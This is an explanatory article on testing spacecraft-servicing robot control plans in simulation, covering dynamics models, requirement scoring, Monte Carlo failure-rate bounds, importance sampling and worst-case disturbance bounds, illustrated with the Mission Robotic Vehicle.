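# Testing space-robot control plans against worst-case disturbances in simulation

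## What is tested, and what a simulator of a space robot contains

Before a space robot moves in orbit, engineers run its control plan in a simulator, a program that calculates how the robot would move and what its sensors would measure. They disturb the simulated robot with pushes, sensor errors and failing parts, and check whether it still does its job without hitting anything. Many teams combine several kinds of test, but they disagree about how much a decision to deploy the robot should rely on each kind of evidence: failure rates from random runs, mathematical bounds, a deliberate search for the worst case, or a supervisor that steps in during operation.

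The Mission Robotic Vehicle is a two-armed spacecraft that nobody will be able to repair after a mistake. It left Cape Canaveral on 21 July 2026 to service satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. SpaceLogistics, a Northrop Grumman company, owns the spacecraft, and the US Naval Research Laboratory developed its arms with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to DARPA's *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites lifts off* (2026), each arm has seven joints and a drive for interchangeable tools, and the vehicle's electric thrusters need about a year to raise its orbit. On that schedule, it is still climbing in December 2026 and starts work in 2027.

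Its first task is to attach three propulsion pods to ageing communications satellites. Those satellites were not designed for servicing, so the arms will grip a part that every satellite has, the structural ring or bolt holes that held it to its rocket, as Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches novel geosynchronous robotic servicing satellite on decade-long mission* (2026) explains. An arm that closes at the wrong moment could damage a working satellite or itself.

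Engineers can change a robot's software after launch. ABC News' *Private mission launches to extend life of out-of-gas communication satellites* (2026) describes how controllers of another servicing craft, Katalyst's Link, sent patches in July 2026 to deal with communication and pointing problems. But software patches cannot repair physical damage such as a bent arm, so the testing has to come first. For the Mission Robotic Vehicle, NASA contributed dynamic simulation tools and software analysis to verify performance.

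### The control plan and the loop around it

A control plan consists of a robot's planned actions and its rules for reacting to measurements. It may be a list of waypoints, a classical controller or a trained neural network, and on a real spacecraft it usually has several layers. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical stack, which would work roughly as follows to install a pod.

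A human operator states the goal, and a mission planner chooses the tasks: approach, inspect, grip, attach. A task layer requests a route for the current task, and a path planner returns waypoints. A trajectory planner converts the waypoints into positions and attitudes (the directions in which the robot faces). A low-level controller compares these with the measured positions and attitudes and outputs thrust or wheel-speed commands, which the actuators carry out. The lower layers report tracking error, arrival time and feasibility to the layers above. Engineers can test all or part of this stack. If they test only the low-level controller on a fixed list of waypoints, they won't detect faults in the mission planner, such as using up the propellant by retrying a failed grip five times.

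In a closed-loop simulation, the plan's commands change the simulated robot's state, which feeds back into the plan. Hobbs and colleagues point out that traditional spacecraft testing often uses pre-recorded data instead. If a plan fires a thruster for one second too long during an approach, the next distance reading in a recording is the same as after a correct firing. In a closed loop, the robot is nearer and faster than it should be, and the next command has to account for that error.

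A disturbance is anything the plan did not command that changes the motion or the measurements, such as an outside force, a sensor error or a failed part. Some of the parts that can fail belong to supervised subsystems, which are sensors, actuators or software components whose behaviour a higher-level program checks and can override, restart or switch off. For example, a program may restart a camera whenever its position estimates jump by an impossible amount. The simulated loop should include the supervising program too, because the robot keeps drifting while the camera restarts. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that an answer from the ground may arrive after the deadline for acting, so such programs have to run on board.

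### The equations of motion

A simulator stores the robot's condition as a list of numbers, called the state, and updates it many times per simulated second. *SmallSatSim* (Schwartz, Hansson and colleagues, 2026), an open-source toolkit for robots in microgravity, gives the standard equations for a single rigid body. Each equation is for the rate of change of one of the state's four parts: the position r of the centre of mass, the attitude q, the velocity v and the spin ω. Position is measured in a fixed outside frame, while velocity and spin are measured along the robot's own axes.

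- **Position:** dr/dt = R v. The matrix R converts velocity from the robot's axes to the outside frame.
- **Attitude:** dq/dt = ½ H(q)ᵀ ω. Here q is a quaternion, four numbers that describe an orientation without the breakdown that three angles suffer in certain positions, and H(q) is a matrix built from them.
- **Velocity:** dv/dt = F/m − ω × v. The first term is Newton's second law, force divided by mass. The second is there because the robot's axes turn: a spinning robot that drifts in a straight line moves "forward" at one moment and "sideways" a quarter turn later, with no force on it.
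- **Spin:** dω/dt = I⁻¹(T − ω × Iω). T is the torque, and I is the inertia matrix, which describes how strongly the body resists being spun about each axis. The last term lets an irregular body tumble in a complicated way even when no torque acts on it.

The force F and torque T come from the thrusters. The simulator multiplies the list of thruster commands u by a matrix B, and the product Bu contains three numbers for force and three for torque. Each thruster has one column in B. The top half of the column is the direction d in which the thruster pushes the robot, and the bottom half is r × d, where r is now the thruster's position relative to the centre of mass.

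With axes pointing forward, left and up, a thruster that pushes the robot forward from a point 0.5 m to the left of its centre has the column (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −0.5). A twin on the right has the column (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, +0.5). If both fire at 1 N, the robot gets 2 N of forward force and no torque. If the right one fails, the robot gets 1 N of forward force and a torque of −0.5 N·m. A 100 kg cube with sides of 1 m has an inertia of about 16.7 kg·m², so after ten seconds it would be turning at 17 degrees per second.

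Schwartz and colleagues model such failures with a function that converts the commanded thrust into the thrust the robot receives. The function returns zero for a thruster stuck off and the maximum for one stuck on, regardless of the command. Other functions cap the thrust, simulate a faulty valve, add an oscillation with noise, or draw a random curve. Users can also add outside forces directly to the equations.

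These equations leave out the orbit and treat the space around the robot as free of gravity, which is nearly true over short times and distances. At the height of the International Space Station, a robot that starts at rest 10 m above its target drifts about 7 cm in one minute and about 7 m in ten minutes. In geosynchronous orbit, the same robot drifts only 3 cm in ten minutes. Whether the omission matters therefore depends on the task. Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the mechanisms that decide the outcome of the task being tested, so the same simulator can have high fidelity for a one-minute grip and low fidelity for an hour of waiting nearby.

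### A base that moves when the arm moves

A robot with an arm is more than one rigid body, and in orbit nothing holds its base in place, so the base moves when the arm does. Suppose a 100 kg robot holds a 10 kg load close to its body and then extends it by 1 m. No outside force acts, so their common centre of mass stays where it was. If the robot moves back by x metres, the load moves forward by 1 − x metres, and 100x = 10(1 − x). This gives x = 10/110, or about 9 cm, so the load moves forward only 91 cm. A planner that treated the base as fixed would stop the gripper 9 cm short of the satellite.

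Swinging the load also turns the robot. Suppose the robot is the 1 m cube from the thruster example, and a light arm swings the same load around the cube's centre at a distance of 1 m. If the arm turns 90 degrees relative to the cube, the cube turns about 32 degrees the other way, so the load sweeps through only about 58 degrees.

For an arm with many joints, the simulator applies the same conservation laws in matrix form. If the robot starts at rest and its thrusters stay off, then MV + Ks = 0, where V is the motion of the base and s is the list of joint speeds. In the straight-line example, M is the total mass of 110 kg and K is the 10 kg load, which gives the 9 cm again. In general, both matrices depend on the arm's pose, so the simulator recalculates them at every step. The thrusters can hold the base still during the movement, but this uses propellant.

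Gripping a satellite changes the matrices abruptly. If the 100 kg robot grips a 2,000 kg satellite and pulls it 1 m closer, the robot moves about 95 cm and the satellite about 5 cm. A controller tuned for an empty gripper may perform poorly right after the robot grips a satellite. Wang and colleagues cite flight experiments on the Japanese satellite ETS-VII as evidence for the coupling between arm and base, and conclude that the model has to change with the stage of the mission.

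### Contact and sensors

When two simulated bodies touch, the simulator has to calculate the force between them. SmallSatSim takes its contact model from MuJoCo, a physics engine that is common in robotics. The model is compliant, meaning it lets the bodies overlap very slightly and pushes them apart roughly as a stiff spring and a damper would. The engineer sets the contact's stiffness and damping. In a docking that Schwartz and colleagues simulated, the vehicle touched the port three times before it settled, with a peak force of 5.73 N. Other contact settings also led to a successful docking but changed the peak force, so within the range they tried, the settings affected the peak force more than they affected whether the vehicle docked.

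A control plan receives measurements, not the true state, so the simulator also needs a model of each sensor. The simplest model delays the true value and adds a constant error and random noise. At a closing speed of 5 cm/s, a delay of 0.4 seconds alone makes a distance reading wrong by 2 cm.

Cameras are harder to model. Glare can saturate the detector and hide features of the target, temperature changes can shift the focal length, and radiation can make pixels switch between good and bad. Wang and colleagues stress that calibration cannot recover a measurement lost to saturation. The robot then needs a new exposure, another viewpoint or a different sensor. A simulator that represents camera problems only as extra noise on a position estimate never tests how the plan handles a lost measurement.

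### What four simulators model and leave out

Developers choose simulators for different jobs, and the gaps follow from those choices. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main families. Schwartz and colleagues compare individual programs feature by feature, including their own. Four of these programs cover most of the range. Basilisk is a framework for spacecraft dynamics. The Astrobee simulator is for NASA's free-flying robots inside the International Space Station. Space Robotics Bench, built on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, provides training environments for many kinds of space robot. SmallSatSim focuses on motion close to another spacecraft.

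| Simulator | Models | Leaves out or treats coarsely |
|---|---|---|
| Basilisk | Orbits, attitude, coupled bodies, sensors | Limited support for contact and realistic images; no parallel runs on graphics processors |
| Astrobee simulator | Free-flyer motion, sensors, the robot's own software | Orbital motion; limited realism in images and dynamics; no parallel runs on graphics processors |
| Space Robotics Bench | Rendered colour and depth images, inertial sensors, many randomised scenes in parallel | Orbital motion; limited accuracy in spacecraft dynamics |
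| SmallSatSim | Rigid-body motion, thruster faults, contact, many randomised runs in parallel | Orbital motion; cameras and most other sensors |

SmallSatSim also inherits the limits of MuJoCo, which Huang and colleagues rate as weak at simulating complex impacts and flexible bodies, a category that includes large solar panels.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Simulation for Planetary Robotic Perception and Autonomy*, reviewed twenty-four simulation works for planetary robots, including Space Robotics Bench. None reported an explicit model of communication limits or of the robot's onboard computer. Space Robotics Bench handles energy and propellant only as penalties within a task, so a simulated robot can lose points for wasting fuel, but the penalty does not stop its thrusters the way an empty tank would.

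A simulation of a servicing robot has to model orbit, arm, contact and cameras together, and none of the four platforms handles all of these well. Huang and colleagues report that teams often have to combine several platforms.

### How a requirement becomes a score

A run produces a record of positions, speeds and forces, and engineers need a rule for deciding from that record whether the run succeeded. In one of their tests, Schwartz and colleagues counted a run as a success if the robot ended within 0.25 m and 0.25 rad of its target position and attitude, moved slower than 0.15 m/s, turned slower than 0.05 rad/s, and met all these conditions for five steps in a row.

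A pass or fail result doesn't show how close a run came to the limit. A requirement score does, because it is positive when a run meets its requirement and negative when it fails, and its size is the margin. One way to compute the score is to subtract the error from the tolerance and divide the result by the tolerance. All the undisturbed runs in that test passed. Their median final errors were 0.074 m and 0.229 rad, which correspond to scores of 0.70 for position and 0.08 for attitude, so the median error was well within the tolerance for position but close to the limit for attitude.

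Other requirements concern the order of events. Engineers often write these in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals that change over time. It starts from simple inequalities, combines them with words such as "always" and "until", and has a scoring rule for each combination:

- "Distance is at least 2 m" scores the distance minus 2.
- "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, and "A or B" the higher.
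- "Always A" takes the lowest score of A over the run, and "eventually A" the highest.
- "A until B" looks at each moment in turn and takes the lower of two numbers: the score of B at that moment, and the lowest score of A before it. The result for the run is the highest value over all moments.

Consider the requirement "stay at least 2 m from the solar panel until docked", where "docked" means that the gap between gripper and ring is at most 5 cm. A simulated approach might produce these values:

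| Time | Distance to panel | Panel score | Gap to ring | Docked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.0 m | +4.0 | 8.00 m | −7.95 |
| 20 s | 4.1 m | +2.1 | 5.00 m | −4.95 |
| 40 s | 2.6 m | +0.6 | 2.00 m | −1.95 |
| 60 s | 2.3 m | +0.3 | 0.50 m | −0.45 |
| 80 s | 2.4 m | +0.4 | 0.02 m | +0.03 |

The robot docks at 80 seconds with a docked score of 0.03, and the lowest panel score before that is 0.3. The run's score is the lower of the two, 0.03, so the run passes. If a push carries the robot to within 1.7 m of the panel at 60 seconds, the panel score falls to −0.3. The whole run then scores −0.3, even though the robot still docks.

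A small change in wording can make the requirement impossible to meet. Every approach would fail "Stay at least 2 m from the satellite until docked", because the robot has to cross the last 2 m before it can dock. The choice of units also affects which constraint is tighter. The score of 0.03 comes from comparing 3 cm of docking margin with 30 cm of clearance from the panel. If the engineers instead divide each margin by its limit, docking scores 0.6 and clearance 0.15. The panel then becomes the tighter constraint, which changes where to look for disturbances that lower the score.

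Scores also define the worst-case disturbance exactly, as the one with the lowest score among all those a test allows. This is the disturbance that brings the robot closest to breaking a requirement or furthest past it. If its score is positive, the plan passes under every allowed disturbance, at least in the simulator. The worst case is hard to find because the number of possible disturbances grows quickly. Suppose the test allows a single push of fixed strength, in one of 26 directions, starting at any whole second of an 80-second approach. Trying every case takes 2,080 runs. With two such pushes there are more than two million combinations, and with three about 1.5 billion.

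## The case for estimating failure rates from random runs

A Monte Carlo campaign simulates a random sample of cases and counts the failures, since no team will simulate all 1.5 billion combinations of three pushes. *Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptical Orbits* (2026) gives a typical set-up, with 300 trials for each of five controllers in its main scenario. For each trial, the computer draws an error in the starting state, an error in thrust that lasts for the whole trial, and a new disturbance at every step. A trial succeeds if the spacecraft ends within 50 m of its target position and 0.5 m/s of its target velocity. It also counts as safe if the spacecraft never breaks a limit on the way. All five controllers are tested on the same draws, so none gets an easier set.

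The method works on any simulator that can accept a set of conditions and return a result. The equations don't need a special form, so engineers can use the method on simulators that combine contact models, rendered images and flight software. It also counts every kind of failure the simulator can produce, such as a collision, an empty tank or a frozen program, even if nobody had thought of it in advance. In *Executive Summary Report*, which covers an Airbus study for the European Space Agency (ESA), Martin (2023) calls campaigns of random runs essential because they capture nonlinear effects that engineers can't easily identify beforehand.

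Random runs give an estimated probability of failure, which a mission manager can weigh against other risks, such as losing the client satellite by not servicing it.

### What a clean campaign shows

Suppose a plan fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean campaign is unlikely, so a clean campaign is evidence that p is small. To turn this into a bound, engineers look for the value of p at which a clean campaign would have only a 5 percent chance:

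(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent random runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The failure rate may therefore still be as high as about 3 percent after 100 clean runs, or 1 percent after 300. To show at the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000, a team needs 2,995 clean runs.

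The formula for the number of random runs doesn't include the number of uncertain parameters. Bai, Tempo and Fu derive the same sample size for control systems in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, and stress this advantage over methods whose computing time can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. The Airbus study's simplified model of a MetOp-SG weather satellite has twenty uncertain parameters in normal operation, including masses, inertias and vibration frequencies. Testing every combination of three values for each would take about 3.5 billion runs. The random campaign needs 2,995 runs, and would need the same number with two hundred parameters.

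The bound applies to the share of disturbances that cause failure, so random runs without a failure can't show that no disturbance breaks the plan. In the example with three pushes, if every combination is equally likely, a failure rate of 0.1 percent still leaves about 1.5 million combinations that break the plan.

The bound also applies only to the plan that ran. If engineers change the plan after a failure and repeat the same draws until all of them pass, they have fitted the plan to the sample, and the formula no longer holds. *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) describes a 1,000-run campaign that avoided this problem. The controller's offline tuning was finished before the campaign, and it had no further training during the runs. The paper adds that the campaign was not meant as a formal proof of stability.

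A campaign doesn't have to be clean to be useful. Hanson and Beard, in *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, explain how NASA decides in advance how many failures to accept. A typical requirement allows a failure rate of 0.27 percent, with at most a 10 percent risk of accepting a design that is worse than that. These combinations of runs and failures satisfy it:

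| Runs | Failures allowed | Highest failure share observed |
|---|---|---|
| 852 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,440 | 1 | 0.07% |
| 1,970 | 2 | 0.10% |
| 2,473 | 3 | 0.12% |

The observed share of failures has to stay well below 0.27 percent because a bad design can have few failures by chance. But small campaigns also reject good designs. Hanson and Beard consider a design that meets the requirement, with a true failure rate of 0.20 percent. If the rule allows at most 2 failures in 2,000 runs, the test rejects this design about 75 percent of the time. The rejection rate drops to about 25 percent with at most 44 failures in 20,000 runs, and is close to zero with at most 509 in 200,000. Extra runs therefore make engineers less likely to redesign a plan that already meets the requirement.

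### One controller, seven conditions

Schwartz and colleagues ran a campaign of this kind in SmallSatSim. They tested a model predictive controller, which repeatedly predicts the robot's motion over the next few seconds and chooses the thrust with the best predicted result. The robot had to reach a target position and attitude under seven conditions, including undisturbed flight and several thruster faults, with 100 trials each. Every trial succeeded in six of the conditions, but about half failed when a thruster was stuck on.

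A single trial could have missed this. In an inspection task around the planned Lunar Gateway station, Schwartz and colleagues ran one trial per condition. With a thruster stuck on, the mean sideways error rose only from 4 cm to 9 cm, although the control effort nearly doubled. An engineer who saw only that trial might have concluded that the controller copes with the fault. The two tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but a single success is weak evidence in either task.

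Each of the six conditions with no observed failures could still have a failure rate as high as 3 percent. Pooling the 600 trials gives a bound of 0.5 percent, but only on the average across the six conditions. One condition could have a failure rate of 3 percent while the other five have a rate of zero.

Pooling all seven conditions would be worse, because the overall failure rate would depend on how many stuck-on trials the engineers chose to run. A better approach is to multiply each condition's failure rate by how often the condition occurs. If a thruster sticks on in 1 of 10,000 approaches and half of those approaches fail, the fault adds 1 in 20,000 to the overall failure rate. Engineers can get the 1 in 2 failure rate from the simulator, but they have to get the 1 in 10,000 from tests and flight records of real thrusters.

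A success count also doesn't show how narrowly each trial passed. All the undisturbed trials passed, but half of them ended within about 1.2 degrees of the attitude limit. This may be partly because a trial stops as soon as the robot meets the success conditions, which would make final errors bunch just below the limit even for a controller that could have done much better. Schwartz and colleagues don't state whether trials stop this way.

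Recording requirement scores avoids most of this problem. Bai and colleagues prove that the sample-size formula also applies to the worst result in a sample. After 2,995 runs, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 in 1,000 further runs would score below the lowest so far.

Schwartz and colleagues also tested neural networks trained to control the robot by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. They compared two training methods, each with and without randomized training, which varies the simulated conditions so that the network doesn't rely on one exact version of the robot. Networks trained with proximal policy optimization succeeded every time in both cases. For soft actor-critic, randomized training reduced the failure rate from 12.0 to 3.4 percent.

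The perfect scores don't show whether randomized training helped the first method, because the test was too easy to reveal a difference. The second method improved by a large amount, but the exact amount is uncertain because Schwartz and colleagues trained five networks from different random seeds and tested them all on the same scenarios. Five failures in the same difficult scenario are weaker evidence than five failures in scenarios drawn separately.

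### Rare failures

Critics object that Monte Carlo campaigns are slow to find rare failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the usual rule that estimating a failure probability of about 10⁻ʳ to within 10 percent takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs. This is because the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so an error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures. For a plan that fails once in a million runs, the campaign needs about 100 million runs.

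In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. They simulated another vehicle cutting in front of the truck and added random errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 random runs, which took 26 hours, the truck never collided. Two methods that deliberately search for failures each found collisions within 300 runs.

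Both results can be true. By the formula above, 2,000 clean runs show that collisions occur in less than 0.15 percent of runs under the assumed errors, and the searches show that collisions are possible. The searches are more useful for repairing the planner, but deciding whether the truck is safe enough also requires knowing how often the errors that cause a collision occur.

Random runs can also show low failure rates with a manageable amount of computing. At Warner and colleagues' speed of about 47 seconds per run, one computer would take four and a half years to complete the 3 million failure-free runs needed to show a rate below 1 in a million. The runs don't depend on each other, so 1,000 computers could finish them in under two days. The computing would cost about $47,000 at the $1.20 an hour that Warner and colleagues assume. Showing a rate below 1 in a billion would cost a thousand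 times as much, which is more than most projects could afford.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the robot will act. A fleet of trucks meets vehicles cutting in every day, while the Mission Robotic Vehicle's first task is to attach three pods. If each attachment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 0.3 percent. 2,995 runs with no failures would support the 1 in 1,000 figure. The objection is therefore weaker for a spacecraft with a few planned operations than for a road vehicle.

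### Importance sampling

When engineers need the probability of a very rare failure, they can use importance sampling, which makes the failure more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. If p(x) is the real probability of a disturbance x, and q(x) is the probability with which the simulator draws it, every failed run counts as p(x)/q(x) failures instead of one. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

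Suppose an approach fails only if three sensors all drop out, and each does so independently with a probability of 1 percent. The true failure rate is 0.01³, or 1 in a million, and estimating it to within 10 percent would take about 100 million runs at the true dropout rate. If each sensor instead drops out in half of the runs, all three drop out in one run out of eight, so 800 runs contain about 100 failures. Each failure is then weighted by (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008, to correct for the higher dropout rate. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.000008 / 800, or 1 in a million.

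The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if the plan has another weakness that the new probabilities don't make more likely to appear. Suppose the approach also fails when all three sensors work but a valve jams, which happens in 1 of 10,000 approaches. The true failure rate is then about 1 in 10,000. In the altered simulator, all three sensors work in only one run out of eight, so 800 runs have only about a 1 percent chance of including this failure. The engineers would almost certainly still report 1 in a million, about a hundred times too low.

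Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, tried the method at NASA on a case with a known answer. A simulated aircraft drifts in gusty wind towards a runway and fails if it lands too far from the centre line. The exact probability of failure is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³, so plain sampling would need more than a trillion landings to produce one failure. They trained a program to choose likely gusts that cause failure, and drew most of the gusts from around its choices. After 10 million landings, they estimated the probability at 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, 19 percent too low.

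That is a large saving, but the standard error was 1.38 × 10⁻¹³, more than 40 percent of the estimate. Lipkis and Agogino warn that a poorly trained program consistently produces underestimates and that the method works less well over many time steps. They suggest adding a plain Monte Carlo campaign, which gives an independent upper limit even if no run fails. In the valve example, 2,995 plain runs without a failure would give a valid limit of 1 in 1,000, though this is much looser than 1 in a million.

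It is also hard to know how far to trust an importance-sampling estimate from few runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed error bound for a limited number of runs, which would make its estimates easier to use in a formal decision.

### What campaigns cost

Computing is only part of the expense, because engineers also have to prepare the campaigns, study the failures, retune the controller and run everything again. Martin broke down the cost of developing attitude and orbit control systems, the hardware and software that point and steer a satellite. Verification and validation made up about 30 to 60 percent of the cost. Simulation campaigns to evaluate performance were the largest item, at 27 percent on Biomass, 28 percent on MetOp-SG and 35 percent on NGSAR.

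Those projects involve satellites without arms, so the shares may differ for a servicing robot. The Airbus study's long-term aim is to cut verification costs by 60 to 80 percent, partly by using worst-case analysis to find critical scenarios before the large campaigns. Martin wants fewer random runs and fewer rounds of redesign, but doesn't propose dropping the campaigns.

### Where the probabilities come from

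A more serious objection is that the estimated failure rate depends on the distributions from which the simulator draws. Bai and colleagues point out that the same plan would have an estimated failure rate of zero if the chosen distribution never produced the conditions that break the plan, and 100 percent if it produced only those conditions. More runs won't reveal which distribution is right. Hanson and Beard likewise warn that large campaigns need correct inputs, "otherwise we are just playing with incorrect statistics".

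One reply is to choose pessimistic distributions. The rendezvous campaign with five controllers drew disturbances uniformly between their limits, because a bell curve would rarely produce values near the limits. Warner and colleagues based their position errors on a requirement for the truck's sensors rather than measurements. They argue that any sensor meeting the requirement should do at least as well as the simulated one. The resulting failure rate is a cautious upper limit and may be far from the rate in operation.

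Drawing uncertain values uniformly over their full ranges doesn't always give a pessimistic failure rate. In *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, Lagoa and Barmish (2002) studied an electronic circuit that had two capacitors of uncertain value and had to keep its output voltage below a limit. The circuit met the limit in 69 percent of runs when they drew both values uniformly over their full ranges, but in only 49 percent when they drew them uniformly from narrower ranges around the centre, because the combinations that broke the limit were concentrated there.

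Lagoa and Barmish therefore look for a result that holds for a class of distributions. They assume that the uncertain parameters are independent, that errors in either direction are equally likely, and that large errors are no more likely than small ones. They prove that the worst distribution in this class is always uniform over some range around the centre, or concentrated at the centre itself. The engineer only has to find the worst set of ranges, which here gives a success rate of 49 percent, the lowest that any distribution in the class can give.

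This answers the objection for manufacturing tolerances better than for faults. A thruster stuck on at full power is a large error in one direction. Cold can weaken a battery and slow a valve at the same time, so the parameters aren't independent. Searching for the worst ranges is easy with two capacitors but soon becomes impractical with more parameters.

Even correct distributions can mislead if engineers mix up two kinds of uncertainty. Some quantities, such as sensor noise, vary from one approach to the next. Others, such as the exact position of the robot's centre of mass, have one value that the engineers don't know. Suppose a campaign draws both at random and 1 percent of the runs fail. The robot may have a 1 percent chance of failing at each attempt, or 1 in 100 possible robots may fail every time while the others never fail. In the first case, the chance of losing at least one of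 three pods is about 3 percent. In the second, it is 1 percent, but a robot that fails would lose all three.

Hanson and Beard separate a rocket's fixed unknowns from the conditions still unknown on launch day. They model a heavy, slow vehicle and a light, fast one, then run a campaign of random simulations on each, varying only the launch-day unknowns. A team with a servicing robot could do the same with the heaviest and lightest client satellites it expects. Where this would take too many campaigns, Hanson and Beard leave the fixed unknowns in the random draws but advise engineers to test them one at a time as well. If the vehicle is very sensitive to one of them, the design has to work even if that value turns out to be bad.

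## The case for proving bounds that hold for every allowed disturbance

Random tests that find no failures can't rule out a disturbance that breaks the plan, so some engineers want to base the decision to deploy a robot on a bound, which is a proof that the requirement score stays positive for every disturbance in a stated set. Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, call Monte Carlo simulation unsuitable for verifying safety for this reason. They are mainly concerned with neural networks, because a tiny change in input can change their output in unexpected ways. ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) makes the same case.

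*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes one controller for a two-dimensional docking benchmark that stayed safe in every test across the whole evaluation region. Its actions in five small regions of states still had to change before the verification program could certify it, and the tests had given engineers no reason to look at those regions. The original controller might not have crashed, though, since a proof can also fail because its bounds are too loose.

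### A worst case worked out by hand

For a simple controller, engineers can find the worst-case disturbance without a computer. Suppose a controller holds a robot at a fixed point near a satellite by acting like a spring and a damper. The robot's displacement x from that point follows the equation

d²x/dt² + 2 z w₀ dx/dt + w₀² x = f

The natural frequency w₀ sets how fast the robot swings around the point, and the damping z sets how quickly the swings die out. The engineers know only that the outside force per unit mass, f, never exceeds W in either direction.

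A steady push of full strength eventually holds the robot at a distance of W/w₀². For a 100 kg robot with w₀ = 0.1 rad/s and a force of 0.1 N, W is 0.001 m/s² and the distance is 10 cm. The robot overshoots this resting point before it settles, and each swing past it is r times as large as the one before, where r = exp(−πz/√(1 − z²)). With z = 0.2, r is about 0.53, so the first swing carries the robot about 5.3 cm past the resting point, to 15.3 cm.

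Now suppose the push reverses at that moment. The new resting point is 10 cm on the other side, 25.3 cm from the robot. The robot overshoots it by 0.53 × 25.3 = 13.3 cm and ends up 23.3 cm from where it should be. If the push reverses every time the robot turns back, which is every 32 seconds, the swings keep growing:

| Time | Reversals so far | Distance from the fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 32 s | 0 | 15.3 cm |
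| 64 s | 1 | 23.3 cm |
| 96 s | 2 | 27.5 cm |
| 128 s | 3 | 29.8 cm |
| 192 s | 5 | 31.6 cm |

The swings approach a limit P, at which each swing is as large as the last. At that point P = W/w₀² + r(P + W/w₀²), which gives

P = (W/w₀²) (1 + r)/(1 − r) = (W/w₀²) coth(πz / (2√(1 − z²)))

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. For z = 0.2 it equals 3.2, so the timed push moves the robot 32 cm, or 3.2 times as far as the steady push holds it. If the robot has to stay within 25 cm, it passes a test with a steady push by almost 10 cm and fails during the third swing of the timed one.

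No other push of the same strength causes a larger displacement. *The ℓ∞ induced norm* (2008) proves this for linear systems in general. The displacement at any moment is the sum of the remaining effects of all earlier pushes. The effect of a short push alternates between positive and negative over time, so a push from 32 to 64 seconds ago counts in the opposite direction from a recent one. The sum is largest when every push has full strength and the direction that makes its remaining effect positive. Adding up the absolute values of these effects gives the bound, which for this loop is the formula above. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) applies the same calculation to false sensor signals to bound how wrong an estimate can become.

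The formula also shows that increasing the damping improves the controller. The factor falls from 6.4 at a damping of 0.1 to 1.4 at 0.5 and 1.1 at 0.7. Once the damping is high enough that the robot no longer overshoots, a steady push is the worst case.

### Why random pushes miss the timing

Suppose a simulator pushes the robot with the full 0.1 N and picks the direction, forwards or backwards, at random every second. Most of the pushes cancel, so the typical displacement is about 3.5 cm. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sums of independent random terms, the chance that the robot is more than 25 cm away at any given moment is below 1 in 30 billion.

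If the simulator picks a new direction every 32 seconds instead, the first three pushes alternate in one run out of four, and the robot breaks the requirement in each of those runs. So a campaign can find the weakness easily, but only if the engineers choose pushes of about the right duration.

Engineers can ignore a 1 in 30 billion event if the real pushes are as random as the simulated ones. But some disturbances are periodic. If fuel sloshing in a tank pushes the robot back and forth with a period of about 65 seconds and a peak force of 0.1 N, the robot swings out to 25.5 cm, even though the force rises and falls smoothly. The argument for a bound is strongest for disturbances like this, where engineers know the maximum force but can't justify a distribution for its timing.

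### Mu analysis

The calculation above assumes that the engineers know the loop exactly. In practice, they are unsure about masses, inertias and the stiffness of solar panels. Structured singular value analysis, or mu analysis, measures how much of this uncertainty a linear control loop can tolerate before becoming unstable.

The engineers first separate the loop into two blocks. M contains everything they know, and Δ contains the uncertain quantities, scaled so that a size of 1 means the full assumed range. A mass of 100 kg ± 10 percent, for example, becomes 100(1 + 0.1δ), with δ between −1 and 1. Each block's output is the other's input. If the uncertainty is large enough, a vibration at some frequency can travel around both blocks and return unchanged, so it never dies out. Mu is one divided by the size of the smallest Δ that allows this:

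μ(M) = 1 / min{size of Δ : det(I − MΔ) = 0}

"Structured" means that only combinations of the assumed form count. For example, if the mass appears in three equations, it has the same value in all three.

The engineers calculate mu over a range of frequencies and take the peak. A peak of 0.5 means the uncertainty could double before the loop became unstable. A peak of 1.2 means the guarantee covers only 1/1.2, or about 83 percent, of the assumed uncertainty. The loop is then certain to be stable if the mass is within 8.3 percent of 100 kg and every other range shrinks in the same proportion.

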